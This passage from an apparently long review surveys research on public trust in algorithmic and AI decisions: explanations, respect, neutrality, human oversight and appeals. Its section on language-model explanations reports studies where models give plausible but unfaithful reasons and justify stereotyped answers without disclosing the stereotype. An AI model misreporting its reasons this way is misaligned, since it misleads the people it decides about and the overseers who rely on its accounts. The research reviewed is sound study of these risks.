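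*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), however, reports two experiments, with 717 and 1,005 people, using a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give the public recommendations. The first compared explaining the procedure, explaining the rationale and explaining both. All three raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. But following a recommendation is easier than accepting a refusal, and people who lose something may read the explanation more critically.

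### Disclosing how the system works

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) varied whether an algorithm was accessible, meaning open to outside inspection, and whether its decision came with an explanation. If only visible effort mattered, accessibility and explanation should help about equally. One experiment concerned a refused visa application, where officials have little discretion, and the other a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more.

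Explanation had a stronger effect than accessibility on how trustworthy people found the decision-making. Some of the benefit extended to the human official involved, so explanations of an agency's software may also affect trust in its staff. However, the effects were not consistent across the two cases. *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China and again found that explanation increased trust. Unlike the original, it found that accessibility also mattered and that transparency had larger effects where officials had more discretion.

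Few applicants could learn much from inspecting an algorithm themselves. Access might still reassure them if they think journalists or experts will inspect it. Whether it does may depend on the country and on how much people trust those inspecting it.

Adding a non-technical explanation to a neutral description of a system also makes people modestly more willing to delegate decisions to it. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) reports this result from a survey of representative samples in France, Germany and Italy, which covered six algorithmic and AI systems in fields including health, finance and public services. Most of the effect came from warmer attitudes, and a smaller part from changed beliefs about the systems. Worries about privacy persisted. Respondents stated what they would delegate in general, so the study does not show how they would react after a system turned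 them down.

### When more information reduces trust

Some of the best evidence on people subject to real decisions comes from students in an online course who had just received their grades. In *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016), students marked one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks for harsh, lenient and unreliable markers. Each of 103 students also marked their own essay, as a measure of the grade they expected.

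Kizilcec randomly assigned the students to three levels of information. The first group saw the grade and read that it came from their peers. The second also read that a statistical procedure had corrected for bias and accuracy. The third got the same explanation and saw the original marks and how the algorithm had changed them. Students then answered questions about fairness, accuracy, understanding and trust, which Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6.

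| Information | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Explanation of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Explanation and original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Students who were disappointed with their result trusted the system more when they read about the procedure, which fits the wider finding that fair procedure matters most after a bad outcome. The gain disappeared when they also saw the marks. Kizilcec suggests that the marks either confused students or drew their attention back to the result.

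However, the published statistics imply that only 15 to 20 students in each of the first and third groups, about half, were disappointed. If the second group was similar, the gain of 0.70 from the explanation has a margin of error of about 0.8 either way. The fall of 0.95 after students saw the marks is more certain, so the study supports the warning about extra detail better than the benefit of a short explanation.

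The German results show that detail about a person's own case can help, so the amount of information can't be the only problem. A causal reason points to one fact that settles the matter, whereas a list of marks lets a disappointed student argue back, for example by citing the one reader who liked the essay. Similarly, the table of everyone's preferences in the snack-sharing experiment annoyed some participants.

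What people believed beforehand also matters. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, found that transparency helped people who had no idea how a system worked, but people who already had a theory could lose confidence because the extra information led them to fixate on flaws. In Kizilcec's course, students who assumed their grade was a simple average may have been unsettled to find it wasn't.

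People may still need the details. A student whose marks were wrongly adjusted, for example, needs to see them to complain. An agency could put the decisive reason first and let people ask for the full record.

### Explanations written by language models

The German letters were short texts that researchers wrote to fit simple facts. Language models can easily write a specific, readable letter for every applicant, even when the decision came from a complex statistical model, but the letter may not be accurate.

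*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) studied AI-written explanations for refused loans, promotions and law school places and for students sent to remedial classes. A prediction model first makes the decision. A method called SHAP then estimates how much each fact about the person pushed the prediction up or down. A language model writes a letter from the three most important facts, their scores and the person's profile. One letter told a loan applicant that the main problem was the 48-month repayment period, when approved applicants averaged around 18 months. Lay readers prefer such explanations to the raw scores.

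The language model that writes the explanation did not make the decision, so it can misreport the reasons. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 100 adverse decisions from each of four datasets, and found plausible but false statements in the explanations. These errors were more common for some social groups than for others because the facts that led to them were more common in those groups. A more faithful model removed those differences, so better models may reduce the problem.

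Asking the language model to make the decision itself would not guarantee accurate reasons either. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compared the factors that most influenced models' answers with the factors the models mentioned, and found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models gave stereotyped answers and then justified them without mentioning the stereotype. An applicant who got such an explanation would have a specific, individual reason of the kind that raised ratings most in Germany, but not the real reason for the decision.

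Several studies suggest that inaccurate explanations can be as persuasive as accurate ones. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people who relied on an AI's explanation trusted it almost equally whether it was sound or a persuasive defence of a wrong answer. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that people shown explanations did not always trust the better of two answers more. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), however, explanations that a model had deliberately falsified lowered users' trust.

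The people in these experiments were using AI for advice or information, not being refused something. Someone who has been refused has a motive to look for mistakes and knows some of the facts better than the agency does. If a letter wrongly stated that the woman in the rent case had two jobs, she would notice at once. But she could not tell whether her back wages had really decided the case, or whether other applicants had lower incomes. False reasons that the recipient cannot check seem the most likely to raise acceptance undeservedly.

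Wording alone can also influence people. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025), in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, varied the tone of AI-written explanations in tasks on films, controversial questions and the risk that a defendant would reoffend. Tone affected what people decided, though in the film and reoffending tasks the effect depended on the reader. Older participants were more susceptible. An agency could therefore test many versions of a refusal and choose the one that draws the fewest complaints, without improving its decisions or its reasons.

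Accurate reasons can make a decision less acceptable. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. If a system marked the woman down because of her postcode, telling her so would explain the refusal but probably make her angrier. A letter falsely blaming her income might satisfy her. Researchers could test this by giving people who have lost something real either the true reason or an equally fluent false one, and recording who appeals. If the false reason leads to fewer appeals, then higher acceptance is a poor measure of whether an explanation accurately describes how the decision was made.

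## Can AI be seen as neutral, and can it show respect?

When people compare AI with human decision-makers directly, they tend to think AI is more impartial but to feel less respected when it judges them. Both reactions can come from applying the same rule to everyone. A city that holds every tenant to one income limit looks neutral, but the woman with the back wages may feel slighted because the limit ignores why her income was high that month. An official who made an exception would show her consideration, but a neighbour who got no exception might call it favouritism.

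### More impartial, but less popular

Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying for jobs at two companies. At one, an experienced manager would use personal judgement to decide whether to hire them. At the other, an AI program would decide from large amounts of data. On average, participants rated the AI as more impartial, at 4.18 on a scale from −10 (human more impartial) to +10 (AI more impartial). Yet 76.7% wanted the manager to decide.

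Participants also thought they had a better chance of getting the job if the manager decided. One explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". So some people may prefer a human because they hope to sway the decision, not because they think a human would be fairer.

In a second experiment, 369 people chose between an official with preferences about applicants' race, gender, age or class and a program designed to ignore such things. The decisions concerned hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans. Their choices depended on whom the official's bias would help:

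| Official's bias | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the participant's favour | 63% | 37% |
| Direction unknown | 37% | 63% |
| Against the participant | 19% | 81% |

Participants said which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to get the job, loan or place. The first and last rows therefore show mainly that people can tell which procedure would benefit them. The middle row is better evidence about impartiality, since participants did not know whether the bias would help or hurt them, and most chose the AI. But they had also read that the program had no such bias, a guarantee people don't get when deciding whether to trust a real system.

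The third experiment suggested bias less directly. Claudy and colleagues asked 318 people to imagine being a shop manager who was either respected or looked down on in the industry, and to choose between a human and an AI interviewer for a new job. The AI was chosen by 19.3% of the respected managers and 41.4% of those who were looked down on, so most people in both groups still chose the human. The managers who were looked down on also felt less qualified than their rivals, so some may have wanted to avoid an awkward conversation rather than a biased one.

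### Race and the red-light camera

Some people face a real prospect of bias from officials. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested whether Black Americans view automated enforcement more favorably when the police are not Black. In December 2019, 394 people, 116 of them Black, read a news story about a dangerous junction where the local government might station police officers or install a red-light camera. A photograph showed either two white officers or two Black ones.

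Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a French-language summary of the study, reports that 59% of the Black respondents who saw white officers preferred the camera, compared with 43% of those who saw Black officers. White respondents' answers did not differ significantly between the two photographs. The summary reports the 16-point difference as statistically significant, but if half of the Black respondents saw each photograph, its margin of error in a simple comparison is about 18 points. The photographs also affected Black respondents' views on related questions, such as whether enforcement would respect people's rights, which makes the result less likely to be due to chance.

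Unlike an officer, a camera applies the same rule to every car and removes the roadside encounter. Among Black respondents who saw white officers, 36% ranked the likelihood of being searched among their top two considerations in judging fairness, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers. This suggests the camera appealed to those who saw white officers partly because it cannot search anyone. Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases* reports that Americans were more open to cameras when they read that cameras limit contact with the police.

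A person who expects contempt from an official loses little when a machine takes over, because the machine can show neither contempt nor respect. The advantage of avoiding contempt may be smaller in a housing office that already sends its refusals by post, because applicants don't meet the staff who refuse them. They would gain only if they believed the software was less biased than the staff.

### The qualities that resist counting

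A decision made without human bias can still seem unfair if people think that removing the bias also removed information about them. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, told 199 Americans that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either managers or an algorithm had chosen which employees. Participants rated the algorithm's decisions as less fair than the managers' (4.21 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale), and the gap was similar for promotions and layoffs.

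Participants guessed that the algorithm used more factors than the managers did (7.5 against 6.0). They thought it gave about as much weight to things like hours worked, but less to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 against 5.43). Newman and colleagues call this reductionism, meaning that a process turns a person's qualities into numbers, or drops them, and then cannot account for how they fit together.

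If that were the whole problem, an employer could solve it by telling staff that its algorithm considers those qualities. The researchers tested this with 1,654 employees of a large private university. The employees read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay, run by either a human resources team or an algorithm. The process considered either countable factors, such as hours and completed projects, or leadership skills, attitudes and potential for growth.

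Both differences had small effects on fairness ratings. The algorithm scored 0.11 standard deviations lower than the team, and processes using countable factors scored 0.18 lower than those considering leadership and attitudes. The choice of factors therefore mattered at least as much as whether an algorithm or a team ran the process. The algorithm's disadvantage was no smaller when it considered leadership and attitudes, so employees may have doubted that software could judge such things properly.

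The gap in the first experiment was more than four times as large, at 0.50 standard deviations. The university study is probably the better guide to how staff would receive such an announcement, because its sample was much bigger and participants were thinking about their own employer. However, only about 16% of the employees contacted took part, and nobody had yet lost a promotion under the new process.

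Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that algorithms shift decisions towards quantifiable data and away from qualitative considerations. If so, the participants were objecting to a real problem. Newman and colleagues suggest that managers could present algorithms as objectively fairer than people. That might improve fairness ratings, but it would not help an employee whose best work the data don't capture.

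### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in a small British city. Participants thought aloud as they read about invented people whom a computer had turned down for a loan or promotion, charged more for car insurance, bumped from a flight or locked out of a bank account. The paper's title quotes one participant's objection, which has become the best-known complaint about algorithmic decisions. The participant objected that the system took no account of the actual ability of a man in one scenario and gave only his chance of success, 20%.

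Others disagreed about whether a computer can treat anyone badly. One called the computer "rude" and "mean", which fits the theory that people respond to computers as social actors. Another said, "You can't really make a judgement about a computer", because it just does what someone tells it to.

The study did not measure how respected people felt, although the phrase has become shorthand for the indignity of automated decisions. Binns and colleagues dropped the survey questions on dignity and respect because people found them hard to apply to a computer. They also had no human decision-maker for comparison. Some participants' complaints were about the use of statistics rather than machines. A participant who disliked judging a man by comparing him with other people would presumably have disliked a human insurer doing so too.

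One of their online experiments supports that reading. In it, 65 people compared different explanations a computer gave for the same refusal. They found the process less fair when the explanation cited a similar past customer who had turned out badly than when it focused on what the applicant would have needed to change.

Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) measured respect in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, and two of their studies asked Americans about real experiences. In the first, 98 people rated a recent job interview in which an AI had evaluated them, and 99 rated one with a human over Zoom. In the second, 195 people who had faced both kinds of evaluator during the same application were randomly assigned to describe and rate one of them. In a third study, 403 people imagined that an algorithm or a manager had written a performance report on them or on someone else.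 All ratings were out of 5.

| Setting | Respect: human | Respect: AI | Gap | Lack of bias: human | Lack of bias: AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview with one or the other | 4.61 | 3.91 | −0.70 | 4.39 | 3.88 | −0.51 |
| Interview process with both | 4.30 | 3.80 | −0.50 | 3.96 | 3.68 | −0.28 |
| Imagined performance report | 3.53 | 2.59 | −0.94 | 3.48 | 3.23 | −0.25 |

AI scored further below humans on respect than on lack of bias in every comparison. In both interview studies, the gap in respect remained after the researchers adjusted for perceived bias, while the gap in perceived bias disappeared after they adjusted for respect. Chun and colleagues conclude that disrespect is the more basic problem. That is plausible, but the two ratings were closely related, and adjusting one for the other cannot show which judgement came first. Feeling slighted may have led candidates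 to see the interview as biased, or the reverse.

The team attributes the loss of respect to a belief that AI does not properly consider people's individual characteristics. Newman and colleagues found something similar but treated it as a problem of accuracy. Accuracy and respect are hard to separate. If the city's system overlooks the back wages, it gets the applicant's finances wrong, and she may also conclude that nobody thought they were worth examining properly.

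The real interviews are especially useful evidence because the participants were themselves subject to the decisions. Respect ratings for the AI interviews averaged close to 4 out of 5. People felt less respected by AI than by a human, but most did not feel insulted. The imagined report produced a lower score for AI and a larger gap between AI and humans, so vignettes may exaggerate how disrespectful people find AI in practice.

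### Is AI more biased or less?

Claudy and colleagues found that people see AI as more impartial than humans, while the participants in Chun and colleagues' studies saw it as more biased. Much of this difference may come from how the researchers asked the question. Claudy and colleagues asked whether a manager or a program was more impartial, which prompts people to think about how machines differ from humans in general. Chun and colleagues asked for ratings of a single evaluator from participants, who may have answered from their overall impression of how it had treated them.

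Neutrality also has two parts, consistency and lack of bias, and AI may do better on the first. In several earlier studies, including the experiment on healthcare workers refused holiday, people rated automated decisions as more consistent than human ones. But a system can consistently apply a biased rule, such as one that marks down every applicant from one postcode.

The results also vary by setting. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer*, college students rated AI graders as fairer than teachers, largely because they thought AI grading was more transparent. A student who suspects a teacher of favouritism is like the participants who expected a biased official. Grading may also seem to require less attention to the person than a job interview does.

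### Good news from an algorithm

The outcome affects how respected people feel, sometimes more than whether a human or an AI made the decision. Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity*, asked 446 North American workers to imagine decisions about hiring, training, work allocation, bonuses, promotion and dismissal. Either a manager or an "AI algorithm" made the decision from the same data, and the result was either good or bad for the participant. The researchers described the algorithm as a series of rules or procedures an AI system uses to decide what to do.

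After a good result, people felt that the manager had treated them with more dignity and respect than the AI had. After a bad result, the difference was not significant, perhaps because a bare refusal may seem cold whoever sends it. But the study had about 190 usable responses in each group and a strict threshold for significance, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than a third of a standard deviation. Chun and colleagues found that AI interviews seemed less respectful even after adjusting for whether people got the job.

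Workers also rated an AI that gave them good news as more respectful than a manager who gave them bad news. Yet they felt more dehumanised by that AI than by that manager, based on questions such as whether the decision-maker had treated them like an object. Ratings of respect may therefore partly measure how pleased people are, while answers about being treated as an object depend more on who decided. A study that measures only respect could miss this objection to AI.

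Participants' written comments show that the outcome affected how they judged the process. Every version of a scenario listed the same data, but 26.3% of the themes in people's comments after good news praised the decision as based on relevant data, compared with 13.2% after bad news. Complaints about irrelevant or missing data rose from 5.1% of themes after good news to 12.2% after bad news. The belief that AI leaves out what matters may therefore be strongest among people it has turned down, and these are the people whose acceptance an agency most needs.

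Feeling dehumanised may matter beyond a single decision. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* found that evaluation by algorithm was related to job satisfaction mainly through a sense of being dehumanised, not a heavier workload. This was a correlation, so employees who were already dissatisfied may have viewed their employer's assessment of them more negatively.

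### Does fair treatment count for less from a computer?

Most studies so far compare humans with AI without varying how fairly each behaves. Ötting and Maier (2018), in *The importance of procedural justice in Human–Machine Interactions*, varied both the decision-maker and the fairness of the procedure in two vignette experiments, with 149 and 145 participants. A human team leader, a humanoid robot or a computer system used a fair or an unfair procedure to allocate new tasks at work in one experiment and training in the other. The researchers expected fairness to matter most with the human and least with the computer.

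In two experiments, Ötting and Maier found that fair procedure improved attitudes, such as job satisfaction, and behaviour towards the employer. They found no interaction between procedural justice and the type of decision-maker in either experiment, and concluded that people react to procedural justice in the same way whether a human or a machine decides.

The experiments were much too small to support that conclusion. Each had six groups of about 25 people. Suppose we compare the benefit of fair procedure under the human with its benefit under the computer, measuring both in standard deviations. That comparison uses four groups, so its standard error is:

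√(1/25 + 1/25 + 1/25 + 1/25) = 0.4

Each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is 2.8 times the standard error. If fair procedure raised ratings by a full standard deviation with a human and only half as much with a computer, each experiment would have had about a one in four chance of detecting that difference. The results are good evidence that fair procedure helps on average across the three decision-makers, but they provide very little evidence about whether it helps equally with each.

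Newman and colleagues did find an interaction between openness about criteria and the type of evaluator. They told 213 students that they were about to record a video interview and that the best performers might get job opportunities. Some students also learned that the evaluator would assess the content of their answers and their facial expressions, posture and tone of voice. This information made the process seem fairer when the evaluator was a human (d = 0.46), but not when it was an algorithm.

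The groups averaged only 53 people, and the criteria may explain the result. People expect a human interviewer to notice a smile or a slouch, but they could find it unsettling to learn that software will score their posture. Henning and Langenbach found the opposite in Germany, where specific reasons for a refusal helped automated decisions more than human ones. Those reasons concerned the applicant's own case, while the students learned only what the evaluator would measure in everyone.

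### Does respect need someone who can respect?

Whether AI could ever match humans on respect depends partly on what respect is. On one view, respect is an attitude, which involves thinking that someone matters and acting accordingly. A program without attitudes therefore cannot respect anyone, however polite its letters are. Some workers in Bankins and colleagues' study thought this way. Of the themes in comments on the AI, about 13% were that it had neither respected nor disrespected the worker, compared with 2–3% for the manager. One worker wrote that it was impossible for an AI to do either.

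This view fits the doubts about AI that the relational model raises, and it explains why courtesy from an official can mean something that the same words from software do not. If the city programs its system to thank every applicant for her patience, an applicant learns nothing from the thanks about what anyone thinks of her.

The opposing view is that respect depends on how a procedure treats people, not on what anybody feels. On this view, a benefits form that demands humiliating details is disrespectful even though a form has no attitudes, and an official who despises applicants can still treat them with respect by giving each a full hearing and a careful decision. *What can agents reasonably endorse*, a philosophical work, evaluates algorithmic systems by whether they respect people's autonomy, including the social conditions that let people act on their own values. Its examples include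 software that assesses defendants' risk and software that evaluates teachers. A system could pass or fail this test without having a mind.

Someone who takes the first view can reply that the form is disrespectful only because people wrote it. That seems right, but it weakens the first view, because an institution that can show disrespect through a form can presumably show respect through well-designed software. The remaining dispute is whether something is missing when no person considers the individual case. The city may care about its tenants in general, and build a careful system for them, without anyone there having thought about this woman.

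Experiments can test which of these things people want. If individual consideration explains why people rate AI as less respectful, an AI that visibly takes account of someone's circumstances should seem about as respectful as an official who does the same. If people want another person to have thought about them, they should still rate the AI lower, however well it responds to their circumstances. But these ratings cannot establish what respect is, because people can feel respected by a skilled fraudster who does not respect them.

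### What conversational AI might change

Most of the algorithms in these studies could not hold a conversation. Newman and colleagues' first experiment described "a computerized decision-making tool", and the workers in Bankins and colleagues' study read about a set of rules. Neither team compared a courteous AI with a curt one. The belief that AI cannot handle what is hard to quantify is much harder to defend for current systems, which can read the woman's explanation in her own words and refer to it in the refusal.

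The spoken AI interview in Fulay and colleagues' experiment made people feel more heard, but the AI did not turn anyone down. People may be less receptive to warmth from a system that has just refused them money for rent, particularly if it says it understands how they feel.

Courtesy is also different from individual attention, and a conversational system can supply either without the other. It can express sympathy while ignoring the applicant's back wages, or address them in one dry sentence. Chun and colleagues' account implies that the dry sentence would make her feel more respected. To test this, researchers could keep the refusal the same and separately vary the decision-maker, the warmth of the wording and whether the letter mentions the applicant's circumstances. They would also need to tell participants truthfully whether an AI or a human wrote the letter, because that label made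 a difference in Kleinert et al.'s research on closeness.

AI could lose some of its reputation for neutrality if it gave individuals more attention. People in Claudy and colleagues' study thought a program was impartial partly because they could not charm it. A system that adapts to what applicants tell it might favour those who are articulate or have learned which stories work, and people who suspect this will have less reason to trust it over an official.

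The city could reduce this conflict by separating the facts it hears from the rule it applies. Its letter might say that the system has recorded $900 of last month's income as back wages, that the limit counts income from every source, and that the same limit applies to every tenant. This would show the woman that the system had registered her situation and had treated her the same as her neighbours. The letter would not make the rule a good one, but it would make clear that if she thinks back wages should not count, her disagreement is with the people who wrote the rule.

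## What do human involvement and a right of appeal add?

A city that automates its rent decisions can still involve an official in three ways. The official can make the final decision after reading the AI's recommendation, which is called a hybrid decision, supervise the system and step in when something looks wrong, or hear appeals from people the system has refused. In experiments, people respond most strongly to a human making the final decision. They also value appeals, but there is little evidence that they value supervision. A human's final say can make a process seem fair even when that person hardly looks at the case, so the higher ratings do not show that anyone is better protected.

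### What job seekers choose

Wang and colleagues' conjoint experiment on AI hiring allows the most direct comparison. In mid-2026 they recruited 1,919 American job seekers, three-quarters of whom said that an AI had evaluated them before. In each of eight rounds, participants chose which of two hiring systems they would rather be evaluated by. They read that the systems used "AI" but not how it worked.

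The systems varied independently in six features. The AI decided alone, screened applicants and left a human to decide among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. It might also offer any of a meaningful explanation, a human evaluation from the start for anyone who asked (an opt-out), a human review after a rejection (an appeal), or an independent audit for bias. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people chose a system, averaged over the other features.

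| Change to the system | Rise in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
| Bias audit | 6.8 |

Respondents valued having a human decide about as much as sparing one in five qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. They chose a system 32% of the time when the AI decided alone and 60% of the time when a human decided after AI suggestions. About 77% of respondents chose systems with a human more often than systems without one, which suggests that the averages don't just reflect a minority with strong views. However, each respondent made only eight choices, too few to measure any one person's preference well.

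An appeal and an opt-out together add 28.5 points if their effects are additive. A fully automated employer that offers both should therefore attract applicants about as well as one that has a human decide but offers neither. In the robot court experiments, an AI that offered a hearing and clear rules similarly matched a human who offered neither. However, both the appeal and the opt-out gave applicants access to a person. The experiment did not include an appeal to another AI system, so it cannot separate the value of a second review from the value of reaching a human.

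The audit came last, perhaps because applicants cannot use it to challenge their own rejections, even if it reveals that a system rejects too many older people.

People may also use a system whose authority they doubt. Wang and colleagues measured perceived legitimacy by asking respondents whether employers that use AI in hiring have the right to decide this way. They also asked whether respondents intended to apply to such employers. Legitimacy averaged 2.85 out of 5 and intention to apply averaged 3.24. About 8% of respondents doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply. An employer that gets many applications therefore can't assume that the applicants accept its use of AI in hiring.

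### Do people want appeals only to correct errors?

The experiment's main purpose was to test the simplest instrumental account, on which the value of an appeal depends on how many mistakes there are to reverse:

value of an appeal = error rate × share of errors it would reverse × value of reversing an error

If the last two terms stay the same, an appeal should be worth three times as much at a 30% error rate as at 10%. With an average effect of 15.6 points, that means a rise from about 8 points to about 23. But an appeal was worth 15.0 points at the lowest error rate, and its estimated value rose by only 0.1 points across the whole range.

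The researchers' equivalence test counts such a change as negligible only if its 90% confidence interval lies wholly between −5 and +5 points.

| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% (points) | 90% confidence interval | Negligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.1 | −2.0 to 2.2 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| Explanation | +1.0 | −1.1 to 3.0 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +1.2 | −0.9 to 3.2 | Yes |
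| Human involvement | −4.6 | −6.7 to −2.5 | No |

The five-point bound is a matter of judgement. Five points is almost a third of an appeal's value, and some people would not call a change of that size negligible. But the interval for appeals is much narrower than the test required. By the formula above, at most about a seventh of an appeal's value could have grown in proportion to the error rate.

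Human involvement had an advantage of about 29 points at the two lower error rates and 24 at the highest. If people valued it because humans correct errors, the advantage should have grown as the error rate rose. The drop was not statistically significant in a second type of statistical model, so it is not enough to conclude that people value humans less when AI makes more mistakes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their results do not support a simple error-correction account, and that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake. They leave open several other explanations. Applicants may trust appeals less when a system makes more mistakes. For example, they might expect an appeal to reverse 90% of errors at a company that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, but only 30% at one that wrongly rejects 30%. Appeals would then correct the rejections of 9 in 100 qualified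 applicants at either company, so even someone who cared only about errors would value an appeal equally at both. Applicants might also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than stated.

A different instrumental motive would produce the same pattern. An appeal gives every rejected applicant another chance at the job, including those whom the system rejected correctly. Someone who only wants another chance has no reason to value it more when the error rate rises. In Claudy and colleagues' research, some people preferred a human interviewer because they hoped to sway the decision, and people might want an appeal to a human for the same reason. The experiment is therefore evidence against error correction as the main motive, but not against self-interest.

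Respondents may also have counted each feature in a system's favour without working out how the features combine. The opt-out results give some reason to suspect this, because the option to ask for a human from the start was worth just as much when a human already made the decision. Respondents who thought carefully about what each feature would do for them would probably have valued the option less in that case, though it would still let applicants avoid the AI's screening or suggestions.

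The appeals in the experiment also cost nothing and took no time, and respondents did not learn how often appeals succeeded. A better experiment would give respondents the success rate and vary it separately from the error rate. If people still wanted an appeal that almost never changed the result, they would probably value it as a sign of respect or accountability.

### Judges who consult an algorithm

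The job seekers chose between systems, but most research on hybrid decisions asks people to rate the fairness of a single system. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study. Its team includes all three researchers who ran the robot court experiments. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say.

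According to Hermstrüwer's (2026) seminar summary, the experiments also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief, both with and without an algorithm. People again rated the algorithm alone as less fair than a human judge. The gap disappeared when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even briefly.

The sample was large enough to make this result informative. If participants were spread evenly over the five versions, each version had about 1,500 people across the two experiments, enough to detect a remaining gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The original gap in the robot court experiments was about three times that size.

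*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in an online experiment with 264 people. Participants rated an AI judge's decisions as less fair in both procedure and personal treatment, but rated hybrid decisions much like human ones. With about 88 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It adds some support to the larger study, but could easily have missed a small disadvantage for hybrid judges.

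In the larger study, the gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Distrust of human judges does not easily explain this, because participants who distrusted judges should also have given the purely human court a low rating, leaving less of a gap to close. Black liberals may have thought that the algorithm was biased and that the judge would follow it. In the red-light camera experiment, Black respondents were more open to automation when the police were White. Both findings suggest that people's reaction to human involvement depends on whether they expect that human to protect them.

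In the American and British surveys that Sargeant reviewed, however, ratings fell even when AI only assisted a judge who made the decision. The British participants may have minded the AI more because its summaries replaced part of the judge's reading, whereas a recommendation adds to it. But that does not explain the American result, so it is too early to conclude that a human's final say always closes the gap.

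### Human-washing

A brief review was enough to close the gap, which is reassuring for a court that wants public acceptance. The danger for the people it judges is what Chen and colleagues call "human-washing", where nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Such oversight raises perceived legitimacy without necessarily making the court more deserving of obedience.

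Suppose the city's AI recommends refusing 400 tenants a day, and one official approves the refusals after spending about a minute on each. Residents might think this as fair as a process in which an official studies every file. The review would not help the woman with the back wages, because the official would not have time to notice them. In that case, a city that cared only about acceptance would have no reason to pay for more officials.

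The hiring experiment also suggests that people notice whether a human is involved more than whether that human could help them. When AI screens applicants first, the human sees only those who pass, so anyone the AI rejects gets no human judgement unless they can appeal or opt out. Yet this arrangement gained 25.7 points over AI alone, about nine-tenths of the gain when a human decided after AI suggestions. The small difference between the two arrangements did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common, even though only a human who sees every application can accept someone the AI would reject.

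An earlier experiment suggests that people can still tell substantial human involvement from token involvement. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans about predicting where violent crime will occur, admitting pupils to schools and assigning refugees to places where they are likely to find work. The study first appeared as a discussion paper in 2022, before ChatGPT, and described the system only as a "computer algorithm". Participants read about one of four procedures and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7 without learning the result of any case.

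| Procedure | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Human always makes their own analysis as well as using the algorithm | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes makes their own analysis | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm decides and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People rated decisions that combined an algorithm with a full human analysis as fairer than decisions by a human alone. When the human usually followed the algorithm, the rating fell by 0.36 points but was still about the same as for a human alone. So the amount of work the human did affected how fair people thought the procedure was.

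The wording may explain why participants were more sensitive here than in the court experiments. The judge in those experiments reviewed cases, even if briefly, whereas these participants read that the official would make no analysis in most cases. People may therefore object to a lack of human review but not to a brief review. The type of decision also differed, since none of the three procedures involved a court.

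The accuracy ratings suggest that people like human involvement partly because of accuracy and partly for another reason. Much of the advantage of the full combination over a human alone came from the belief that it would be more accurate. But people rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone even though they thought the two were about equally accurate, and adjusting for accuracy hardly changed that gap. Expected errors also did not fully explain why people wanted a human to decide in Bansak and Paulson's experiment.

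Participants also said whether they would want each procedure if the decision affected them personally, and whether they would want it for the public. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found no sign that the two sets of answers differed. But participants only imagined being affected, so this is weak evidence of how people would react if they were actually refused something.

### Deciding and supervising

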